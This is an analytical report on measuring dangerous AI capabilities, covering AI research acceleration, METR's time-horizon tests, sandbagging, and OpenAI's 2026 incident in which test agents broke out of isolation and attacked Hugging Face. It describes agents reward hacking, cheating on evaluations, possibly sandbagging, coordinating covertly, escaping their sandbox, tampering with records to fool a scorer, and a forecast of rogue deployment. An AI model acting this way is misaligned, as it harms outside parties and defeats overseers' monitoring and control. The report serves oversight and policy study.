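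Only the November survey had a pass mark set in advance. Anthropic would rule the capability out if fewer than half of the staff thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the model less than tripled the median person's productivity. The first condition is lax, since eight of 18 experts could have said that the model had crossed the threshold without affecting the result. In April, staff put their productivity with Mythos Preview at about four times what it would be without AI. That figure is a geometric mean, which may differ from the median, but the model would probably have failed the second condition, so Anthropic could not have ruled the capability out under the November rule.

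### The test of a twofold acceleration

Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years' progress in one. Suppose developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year, not an 18-fold one.

The test is whether AI caused the doubling, because Anthropic wants to detect a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Progress could also speed up because the company hired more people or bought more computers. Anthropic therefore first measures whether progress has sped up, and looks for the cause only if it has.

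Anthropic measures progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed to combine many benchmarks into one score. It fits one line to the scores of its older leading models and another to those of the newer ones, then divides the second slope by the first. For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which model Anthropic chose as the turning point. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure such a capable model precisely, so its score on the index was very uncertain.

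For most choices of turning point, the measured pace may well have doubled. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused this. It interviewed the people involved, who attributed the gains Anthropic could identify to human research. These interviews are its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details would reveal research secrets. Anthropic says it gave external reviewers more detail.

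It also argues that a fourfold gain in productivity doesn't mean fourfold progress, because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. It estimates that Mythos Preview speeds up progress by less than two times, and that reaching two would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. If progress rises as a constant power of productivity, this implies a power of about 0.19:

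40<sup>0.19</sup> ≈ 2, and 4<sup>0.19</sup> ≈ 1.3.

On this reading, Mythos Preview makes Anthropic's progress about 30% faster. But if the power were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would already double the pace (4<sup>0.5</sup> = 2). The finding therefore depends heavily on an estimate that outsiders can't check.

Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, or the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up mainly on the positive claims. Its February survey had the same bias, because both times it checked the answers that pointed towards danger.

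Anthropic based its decision mainly on its everyday experience of the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer judged from staff reports and from watching the work that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one published example, the model finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly with identical code, in search of a lucky measurement. In an outside test, however, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, work that the testers estimated would take an experienced engineer between several days and a week. Anthropic said it was less confident in this decision than in the one for any earlier model.

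### How the signs of 2026 fit together

The evidence since then seems mixed. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Yet in its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technologist Ramez Naam argued that progress had not kept accelerating and interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

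An example with invented numbers shows how AI could write most of the code without doubling the pace of research. Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 40 to write code, 30 to wait for experiments, and 30 to choose ideas and interpret results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 64 days, which is 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would take 60 days, which is only 1.7 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement in July that the speed-up was mostly in engineering, with less effect on research judgement.

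The 26% figure measures how much work Claude leads under human supervision. That amount can grow quickly with little effect on overall progress if the work is routine or if people then have to wait for computing power. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so errors in the models' judgments could affect the index. The figure is for August, after the Opus 5 decision, and any effect on progress would show up only in later models.

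Naam's reading could be correct even if AI already contributes a lot. Research may get harder as the easier discoveries run out. If the pace would have halved without AI, but AI doubled it, the measured rate would stay flat. Anthropic compares progress with what it would expect without AI, so this would count as a doubling under its definition. But it also says that if it detects no overall acceleration, it can be reasonably sure that AI is causing none. That inference fails if progress would have slowed without AI.

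These signs are therefore compatible, but they don't establish how much faster AI makes research. Randomly assigning similar projects to teams with and without AI would be a more direct test, though a company that believes AI makes its researchers several times as productive would expect the teams without it to get much less done.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the three time horizons

Outside testers face a different problem, which METR encountered in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the model doesn't necessarily run for that long. METR uses more than 100 coding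 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

In an earlier case where the method worked normally, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350, and found it in line with the trend.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR (2026) says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

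| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving three honestly, failing two and cheating on five. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30% and assumes the model could not have solved any of the five tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives 80% and assumes the model could have solved them all. Ignoring those attempts gives 60% and assumes the five tasks were typical of the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat more on tasks they find hard. In METR's test, leaving out the cheating also removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

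Counting cheating as failure makes sense for estimating how useful a model is now, since a model that fakes its results isn't much help with research. It makes less sense for ruling out a capability, because a model may cheat on a task it could solve honestly, and better training or instructions might stop it from cheating. METR thinks the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats.

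METR did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so its judgement came mostly from what it would have believed without the test. That judgement may well be right, but an expert who started out more worried would have found little in the test to change their mind. A precise time horizon would not have settled the question either, because none of the three companies specifies what time horizon would cross its threshold.

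OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR says that OpenAI reviewed it for confidential information and that METR changed none of its conclusions in response. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When a low score may be deliberate

A low score can also mislead if the model was *sandbagging*, or deliberately holding back. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more often than its methods can detect, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The report considers that a model might underperform because someone told it to, or because a low score could improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring.

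Sandbagging is mostly a possibility so far. Anthropic found elevated awareness of being tested in Opus 5, though less than in some other recent models, and found no sandbagging in its monitoring. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which also reasoned about its test environment. But a model that sandbags well would leave little trace, so not finding it is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

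The possibility alone makes a low score less informative. Suppose that a model without a dangerous skill fails a test 95% of the time and a model with it fails 20% of the time. A failure is then 4.75 times as likely if the model lacks the skill. If three in ten skilled models deliberately fail, the failure rate among skilled models rises to 44%:

30% + (70% × 20%) = 44%.

A model that lacks the skill is now only about 2.2 times as likely to fail as a model that has it, so the same low score is much less reassuring. Sandbagging doesn't weaken a high score in the same way, because a model can't fake a skill unless it cheats.

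Anthropic tries to make its tests more realistic by building them from records of real work, and it separately gathers evidence by monitoring models in everyday use. For AI research, everyday use has become the more important source of evidence. Opus 5 beat the best human results on all but two of the company's automated research tasks, so there are few low scores to interpret. A model could also hold back in everyday use, but it would have to do so consistently across many researchers and tasks.

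METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, but it means that either more or less misbehaviour could be a warning sign. To tell a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour, testers would need deeper access to a company's systems, which METR says a traditional test before release can't provide.

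### A threshold based on a break in the trend

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that doesn't depend on staff surveys or on how much work AI leads. A model would cross it if AI progress ran at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index:

rate of progress = (new model's score − earlier model's score) ÷ time between their releases.

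Both models must come from the same company and be at least three months apart. The trend comes from a fixed period, such as 2024. If it included the latest models, a gradual acceleration would raise the trend along with the rate, and the threshold might never trigger.

They tested the rule on Mythos Preview with scores read off Anthropic's chart. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year. To reach five times the earlier trend, Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175.

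This measure proved unstable over the next few months. In July, Anthropic put Opus 5 at 162.1, only about one point above Anterola and colleagues' figure for Mythos Preview. That is a rate of less than 5 points a year, under a third of the trend. Anthropic recalculates all its scores each time, so they are not exactly comparable, but a company's measured rate can evidently swing from well above the trend to well below it between releases.

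Measurement error is a good reason to require a large break over such a short period. The 95% interval for Opus 5 runs from 158.0 to 167.3, and the interval for Mythos 5, which has a similar score, is nearly as wide. If such errors are independent, the difference between two scores is uncertain by about 6 points either way.

| Acceleration | Period | Gain on trend | Gain if accelerated | Extra gain |
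|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 months | 4 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| Fivefold | 3 months | 4 points | 20 points | 16 points |
| Twofold | 1 year | 16 points | 33 points | 16 points |

An error of 6 points could hide or mimic a doubling in the pace of progress over three months, but not a fivefold acceleration over the same period. A doubling that lasted a full year would be as easy to detect as the three-month fivefold acceleration, because the extra gain is the same.

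Moving at five times the trend rate for three months or at twice that rate for a year produces one extra year of progress. Anterola and colleagues use this equivalence to argue that all three companies have implicitly accepted their rule as a minimum. But the two rules would catch different cases. A company that moved at four times the trend rate for a year would gain three extra years of progress without ever crossing the proposed threshold, though it could have crossed Anthropic's long before the year ended. A common minimum would work better if either a fivefold acceleration over three months or a twofold acceleration over a year triggered it.

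The proposal would also trigger late, after the company had made 15 months of ordinary progress in three months. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they measure past progress, so a new model's score reflects the help that earlier models gave and not what the new one will contribute. Anthropic wants its own threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, and a measure of past progress alone can't ensure that.

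The rule doesn't identify the cause of an acceleration either. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether computing power also jumped, but they would consider extra safeguards even if AI was not responsible, because faster progress makes other dangers worse. Anthropic objects to a threshold that more staff or computing power could trigger, because it would not single out the feedback loop. If the threshold is meant as a general precaution, Anterola and colleagues have the better argument, because faster progress gives defenders less time to prepare, whatever its cause.

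The rule's main advantage is that outsiders can apply it to published scores. But they would have to use release dates, so a company could stay below the threshold by delaying the release of a model its own researchers were already using. Anterola and colleagues say outside audits may then be needed to see what a company's unreleased models can do.

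## How severe was the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Unlike a test score, the attack harmed another company. Almost everyone who studied it found it serious, though some saw it as a badly run test and others as an early stage of humans losing control of AI.

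OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of the prototype and of GPT-5.6 Sol with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. By OpenAI's account, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI noticed suspicious activity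 only on 19 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

### A badly isolated test

The mildest interpretation is that the test was at fault. In the opinion article *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, O'Brien (2026) attributes recent AI breakouts to flaws in evaluations rather than to rogue models. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

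Some of the exercises were probably impossible, which gave agents a reason to look for another way to pass. Of the 898 exercises, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed in their messages. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, calculates that agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an exercise that no model had solved as one that some model had. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability.

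OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed some of the messages, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were messaging each other and using a shared service to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the shared service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios covered the early signs in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

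If the test was the problem, the next model should be safe to study in a well-isolated environment with exercises it can solve. But isolation is hard to achieve, as the repair in early July showed. Agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight on 8 July, and they went on to exploit a previously unknown weakness. The next model will probably be better at finding such weaknesses, so the same isolation measures will give less protection.

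Bouke examined 22 incidents in which agents overstepped their limits or tried to, and found that the environment let the agent out in 20 of them. This supports the case for better isolation, but it doesn't show that the agents were harmless. Companies mostly report attempts that succeeded, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents try to get out and fail.

### Agents seeking to score well

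OpenAI accepts part of the criticism of its test. It calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible exercises, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their tasks. But it also blames the models' training, which had taught them *reward hacking*, or earning a good score without doing the task as intended.

When OpenAI reviewed its past training runs, it found that cheating and probing of forbidden systems had become more common as training went on. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, which made it more likely to happen again. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward.

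Hugging Face's own investigation offers some support for this explanation. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

METR found that the agents were trying to pass the exercises. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any exercise. They didn't rely on this method because they believed that the automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on a check for cheating, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

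If this explanation is right, the next model will overstep its limits whenever cheating looks like the only way to get a good score, and better training should make this rarer. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Even then, a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once could still have a few that try.

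METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments that would help the others but were likely to ruin their own attempt at the exercise, sometimes under pressure from agents that acted as recruiters. A wish to score well doesn't easily explain this behavior. OpenAI's explanation is that it trains models to work together through an official tool, and that the agents carried this habit over to channels it never approved.

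### An early loss of human control

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, takes a much darker view. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she says that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her impression of how far AI behaviour has moved from ordinary cheating towards a takeover, not the probability of one, and nobody knows how to measure that distance. Bouke reports that a United Nations scientific panel also treated the break-in as an early warning of loss of human control.

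Cotra's evidence is the scale of the cooperation, the ambition of the agents' projects and their efforts to cover their tracks. METR looked at 533 agents that were already exchanging messages when the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. They recognised the attack was outside their task, but thought the group's research into cheating would be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions.

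From this, Cotra predicts that leading agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment" within six months, in which they keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring as the company gave them more of its work. She wrote this at the end of August 2026, so the six months end around the end of February 2027. The later steps of her prediction are harder to test than the first because she expects future agents to hide better.

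The main weakness in Cotra's argument is that the agents were not hiding from people. Whenever METR saw an agent reason about tampering, the agent was trying to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers. Cotra agrees, but thinks the agents could easily have hidden from people if they had tried. One reader who replied to her post suggests a simpler explanation than "rogue agency": a system that tries very hard to complete a task finds that messages and concealment help it do so.

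The agents also never found the general method of fooling the scorer that they were looking for. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong about METR's findings, quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to join. But about 700 agents took part, so one refusal is not very reassuring.

### Facts, motives and predictions

The three interpretations share most of their facts. The clearest factual conflict is over whether tampering changed the records OpenAI relies on. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All were small, obvious tests. OpenAI and METR may be describing different copies of the records, but neither report reconciles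 the two statements.

METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, as agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI reports that agents broke further into its own systems by 19 July, and METR can't rule out that agents learned to erase evidence after the 13th. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. A reader of the LessWrong post criticised the access terms as extremely restrictive, though METR says that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

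METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts and only six days at OpenAI, so it left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that these agents made mistakes and may have described the attackers too charitably or made the cooperation sound more impressive than it was. Such errors could make the incident look less or more severe.

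OpenAI and METR also disagree about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says they were after solutions to steal, while METR says most were after information about the scorer. METR's account is more convincing because it explains why agents that could already generate the answers kept going, though it doesn't fully explain why so many joined. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. If so, the next model may need training in whose instructions to follow. That training might not be enough if the agents joined because of a more general tendency to help each other.

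OpenAI's and Cotra's assessments of severity differ mostly because of their predictions. They could agree on every recorded action in July and still disagree about what a more capable model would do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants independent investigations to answer, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's work at OpenAI did not cover that question.

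Evidence from other models is mixed. In Bouke's collection, Google's Gemini broke into outside systems three times and stopped each time after identifying the target as real. An Anthropic research model also stopped its attack after detecting that it had reached an unrelated system. But agents continued in 13 of the 22 incidents. Test results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next leading model, were also mixed.

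### Three scales, three grades

Several organisations have proposed scales for incidents like this one. Three of the scales predate the break-in, and applying them to it takes some interpretation.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy research organisation, adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven indicators, such as deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and sets warning levels from 0 (no signs) to 5.

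| Level | Conditions | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signs appear only in research or controlled tests | Only if the place where the agents started decides the level |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator | Yes |
| 3 | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern | Not by itself |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm | It meets all but the first |
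| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections don't work and harm is widespread | No |

Level 1 is hard to defend because the break-in harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. The choice is between Level 2 and Level 4. The case for Level 4 is that at least three indicators were present. The agents acquired resources without permission. They coordinated with other AI systems in a way that got around human control, which IST counts as manipulation. They also competently pursued an unintended goal that training had rewarded, which IST calls goal misgeneralisation. The break-in also caused measurable harm, and the agents attempted concealment, although they meant to deceive a scorer, not a person.

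IST's summary separates the four conditions for Level 4 with semicolons, so it isn't clear whether an incident has to meet one or all of them. If it has to meet all four, the break-in doesn't qualify, because there were no widespread production incidents. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), one of the framework's creators says that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether the situation can, in theory, be reversed. That points to a lower level, since OpenAI was able to deactivate the prototype. But the same answer lists concealment, real harm and a system that works against safety mechanisms as signs of Level 4.

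A second scale is meant to show when an incident needs an international response. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, use eight criteria to sort each incident into "escalate", "alert" or "discard". Most incidents count as "escalate" only if they cause severe harm and spread across borders. Three kinds are exempt from that requirement: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and loss of developer control. Gomez and colleagues took the idea from public health, where countries have to report even a single case of smallpox immediately.

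The break-in counts as "escalate" if OpenAI lost control of its agents. OpenAI clearly lost control in the ordinary sense, because for days hundreds of agents did things that it had forbidden and didn't know about. It is less clear that OpenAI lost control if the term means that a developer can no longer stop its system. In that case, the break-in would probably get an "alert", the grade for a narrowly averted disaster that reveals a weakness other systems may share. When Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten earlier cases, they gave an "alert" to one about an autonomous agent that pursued the wrong goals, even though they had classed it under loss of control.

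The third scale comes from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, in a report known as the Loss of Control Playbook. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, placed 12 scenarios from earlier writing on two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly, and *persistence* is how hard the harm is to stop. They then divided the range into three degrees:

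- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe and permanent as possible, like human extinction.

An event rises from a deviation, the lowest degree of severity, to the next degree when it does enough economic damage for the US government to treat it as a national event. Neither OpenAI nor METR describes damage near that scale, and the attack on Hugging Face ended within three days, so it was a deviation.

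| Scale | Most natural grade | What decides it | Grade on another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| IST warning levels | Level 4 of 5 | Several indicators, concealment and some harm | Level 2, if Level 4 also requires widespread production incidents |
| International escalation | Escalate | OpenAI lost control, whatever the harm | Alert, if control is lost only when the developer can't stop the system |
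| Loss of Control Playbook | Deviation, the lowest degree | Limited damage and quick containment | No change |

The scales disagree mainly because they treat actual harm differently. The Playbook grades the damage an event does and how hard it is to stop. IST and Gomez and colleagues also count how the system behaved, because they want to warn people before the damage becomes large. An incident can do little harm and still be strong evidence that a worse one is coming, so the Playbook's low grade doesn't contradict the others. But a reader who saw only the word "deviation" could easily be reassured. Stix and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that people will keep raising alarms over minor events and the public will stop believing in the danger.

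The alternative grades in the table depend on whether OpenAI could have stopped its agents. There is evidence for both answers, though the problem was more that OpenAI lost track of its agents than that it couldn't stop them. OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July for reasons METR doesn't know, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. OpenAI's repairs in early July had also failed almost immediately. But once OpenAI understood what was happening, on 20 July, it began to contain the agents, and it later deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

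### How consistently readers code the same incident

A scale helps only if different people who read the same report give it the same grade. Bouke tested something similar. After he recorded the main features of his 22 incidents, a second reader answered three of the same questions without seeing his answers. The paper doesn't describe this reader.

| Question about each incident | Same answer | Kappa |
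|---|---|---|
| Did several agents coordinate? | 86% | 0.74 |
| Did the agent stop or ask for help when it should have? | 77% | 0.62 |
| Could the agent have done its task without breaking the rules? | 55% | 0.33 |

*Kappa*, or Cohen's kappa, measures how far two readers agree beyond what chance would produce. Two people who each answered "yes" at random half the time would agree on about half of all cases, so 50% agreement between them would mean nothing. The formula is

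kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. On the last question, the two readers gave the same answer for 12 of the 22 incidents, or 54.5%. The reported kappa implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 32%:

(0.545 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.33.

So the readers achieved only about a third of the agreement possible beyond chance. These figures are imprecise because they are based on 22 incidents. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.64 for this kappa and about 0.5 to 1 for the coordination kappa.

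When many agents work together, incident reports usually include that fact, but they often leave out whether an honest solution existed. In almost all the disagreements on that question, one reader inferred an answer and the other put "unknown". Bouke therefore attributes the low agreement to the incident reports, and wants companies to state whether the task was possible.

The missing information matters because the case for blaming the test depends partly on some of its tasks being impossible. Estimates of how many are impossible differ even for the Hugging Face break-in, which is unusually well documented. The developers of ExploitGym think about 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible, while OpenAI counts 22% that no model has solved, some of which may be very hard but possible.

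Bouke's readers did not rate severity, which requires more judgement than any of the three questions they answered. Agreement on severity would probably be lower, as it was among the psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers.

### Whether scales reduce disagreement

After comparing the two sets of answers, Bouke tightened his rules. A reader may now record that an agent failed to stop only if the report says that it carried on. If the report doesn't say either way, the reader records "unknown". This should make readers more consistent, but it can't reveal what the agent did, and two readers who both record "unknown" may still disagree about what happened.

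Similarly, severity grades depend on how terms are defined. If everyone accepted one definition of "loss of developer control", they would probably give the break-in the same grade under the framework for international escalation. People who now disagree about its severity would then argue about the definition instead. Gomez and colleagues found in their own tests that the rules for escalating an incident worked only as well as the definitions and data behind them.

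Turning the dispute into one about definitions is still useful, because people can settle a definition before an incident, when nobody knows which company it will embarrass. It also shows exactly what they disagree about. Someone who grades the break-in as an "alert" has to claim that OpenAI could have stopped its agents, and others can check that claim against the record. But no definition can settle the disagreement about what the next model will do.

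People also can't apply a severity scale to facts they haven't noticed. Agents first gained administrator control of OpenAI's shared service on 26 June, which a strict rule might have counted as a loss of developer control. The staff who responded to the alert the next day did not know this, because OpenAI only discovered the takeover on 5 July. A scale based on damage to outsiders would have given them even less reason to act, since the attack on Hugging Face was still two weeks away.

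### What changed afterwards

Hugging Face shut the agents out and cancelled the exposed credentials. OpenAI made or began many more changes. Some add layers of protection so that one unknown weakness can no longer let an agent out. High-risk tests now run in virtual machines with two independent barriers around their network access, and the tests are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly through another service. OpenAI is also changing its training to discourage cheating and to make agents more resistant to messages from unverified sources.

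Of OpenAI's changes, a new rule about alerts bears most directly on ambiguous warning signs. Automated monitors read agents' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the staff on call let the test continue although they had found that its agents were messaging each other. Under the new rule, doubt about whether a sign is a false alarm would be a reason to stop. Staff can act before they agree on how severe a sign is, much as a company that can't rule out a dangerous capability adds safeguards before it knows how dangerous the model is.

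OpenAI is also developing its own severity levels, each with a required response. They will cover attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents, so staff will have to respond to this behaviour even if it hasn't harmed anyone. OpenAI's August report didn't specify which behaviour belongs at which level.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. The monitoring also works best when agents write out their plans openly. The agents did so in July, and METR quotes one that wrote about whether anyone was recording its thoughts. Later models may write out less of their plans, since GPT-6 Astra already has more control over its written reasoning.

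## Who should set thresholds: a survey of 166 experts, company frameworks and the law

OpenAI is writing the severity levels for its own incidents, and it judged for itself that its safeguards were good enough to release a Critical model. Companies have made most such decisions so far, usually about products they wanted to release. Experts on AI policy largely think companies should not set thresholds alone, but they agree less about what should replace that.

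### What 166 experts agreed on

In autumn 2024, the OECD, an international organisation that advises governments on economic policy, worked with GovAI and the University of Oxford to survey experts. They invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how strongly these experts agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

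| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has exceeded a threshold | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Companies should make it public if a model exceeds any threshold | 0.81 |
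| Governments and companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Companies should set them for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The experts didn't trust either companies or governments to set thresholds alone. They preferred mixed panels, but the statement about panels leaves out how a panel would decide. As with the biological forecasts, the result could depend heavily on how the panel combines its members' estimates. Whoever picks the members and the voting rule would therefore have much of the power that the panel is meant to share.

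The experts thought a company should notify its board (1.20), an independent public body (1.16) and the government (1.04) if its model exceeds a capability threshold. They were less supportive of telling everyone.

### What divided them

The experts were most divided on whether some thresholds should use training compute (average score 0.28). They agreed that compute should not be the only test of whether a model's risk is unacceptable (1.20), and mildly favoured using it to select models for closer examination (0.68). The 45 participants in a public consultation held similar views. Twenty-five called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted to combine it with other kinds of threshold.

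The experts wanted thresholds to have a justification (an average score of 1.42), but none of the methods for justifying a risk threshold had much support. Using expert opinion averaged 0.63, using limits from other industries 0.61, and using cost-benefit analysis 0.59. Basing thresholds on risks people already accept in daily life, such as driving, averaged −0.02.

They were also unsure how many tiers of risk threshold there should be, and about a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed that there should be more than two. On average, they disagreed with having a "single risk threshold for unacceptable risks" (−0.67) but agreed that there should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable (1.25). This is probably because they wanted separate limits for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage, an idea that averaged 1.22.

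Schuett and colleagues conclude that the experts agreed a company should report a breach but not on what else it should do, though the average responses suggest somewhat more agreement. The experts supported extra safeguards when a model exceeds a capability threshold (1.23), and a pause if the company can't provide adequate ones (0.83). They were divided over whether the response should be automatic. Responses averaged exactly 0 on the statement that exceeding a risk threshold should *not* trigger a strict rule, because risk estimates are unreliable.

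Even where the experts were most divided, they disagreed fairly mildly. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers spread around the average, was never above 0.97. It would have been 2 if half the experts had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed.

Private-sector respondents wanted less outside scrutiny than the others did. They averaged 0.5, and everyone else 1.33, on whether a company should notify an independent public body when it exceeds a capability threshold. On using compute to pick out models for scrutiny, they averaged −0.17 and everyone else 0.79. Their interests may have affected their opinions, though people who work in companies may also know more about the costs. The private-sector sample was small. All the averages Schuett and colleagues print for it are multiples of 1/12, which suggests only 12 or 24 respondents.

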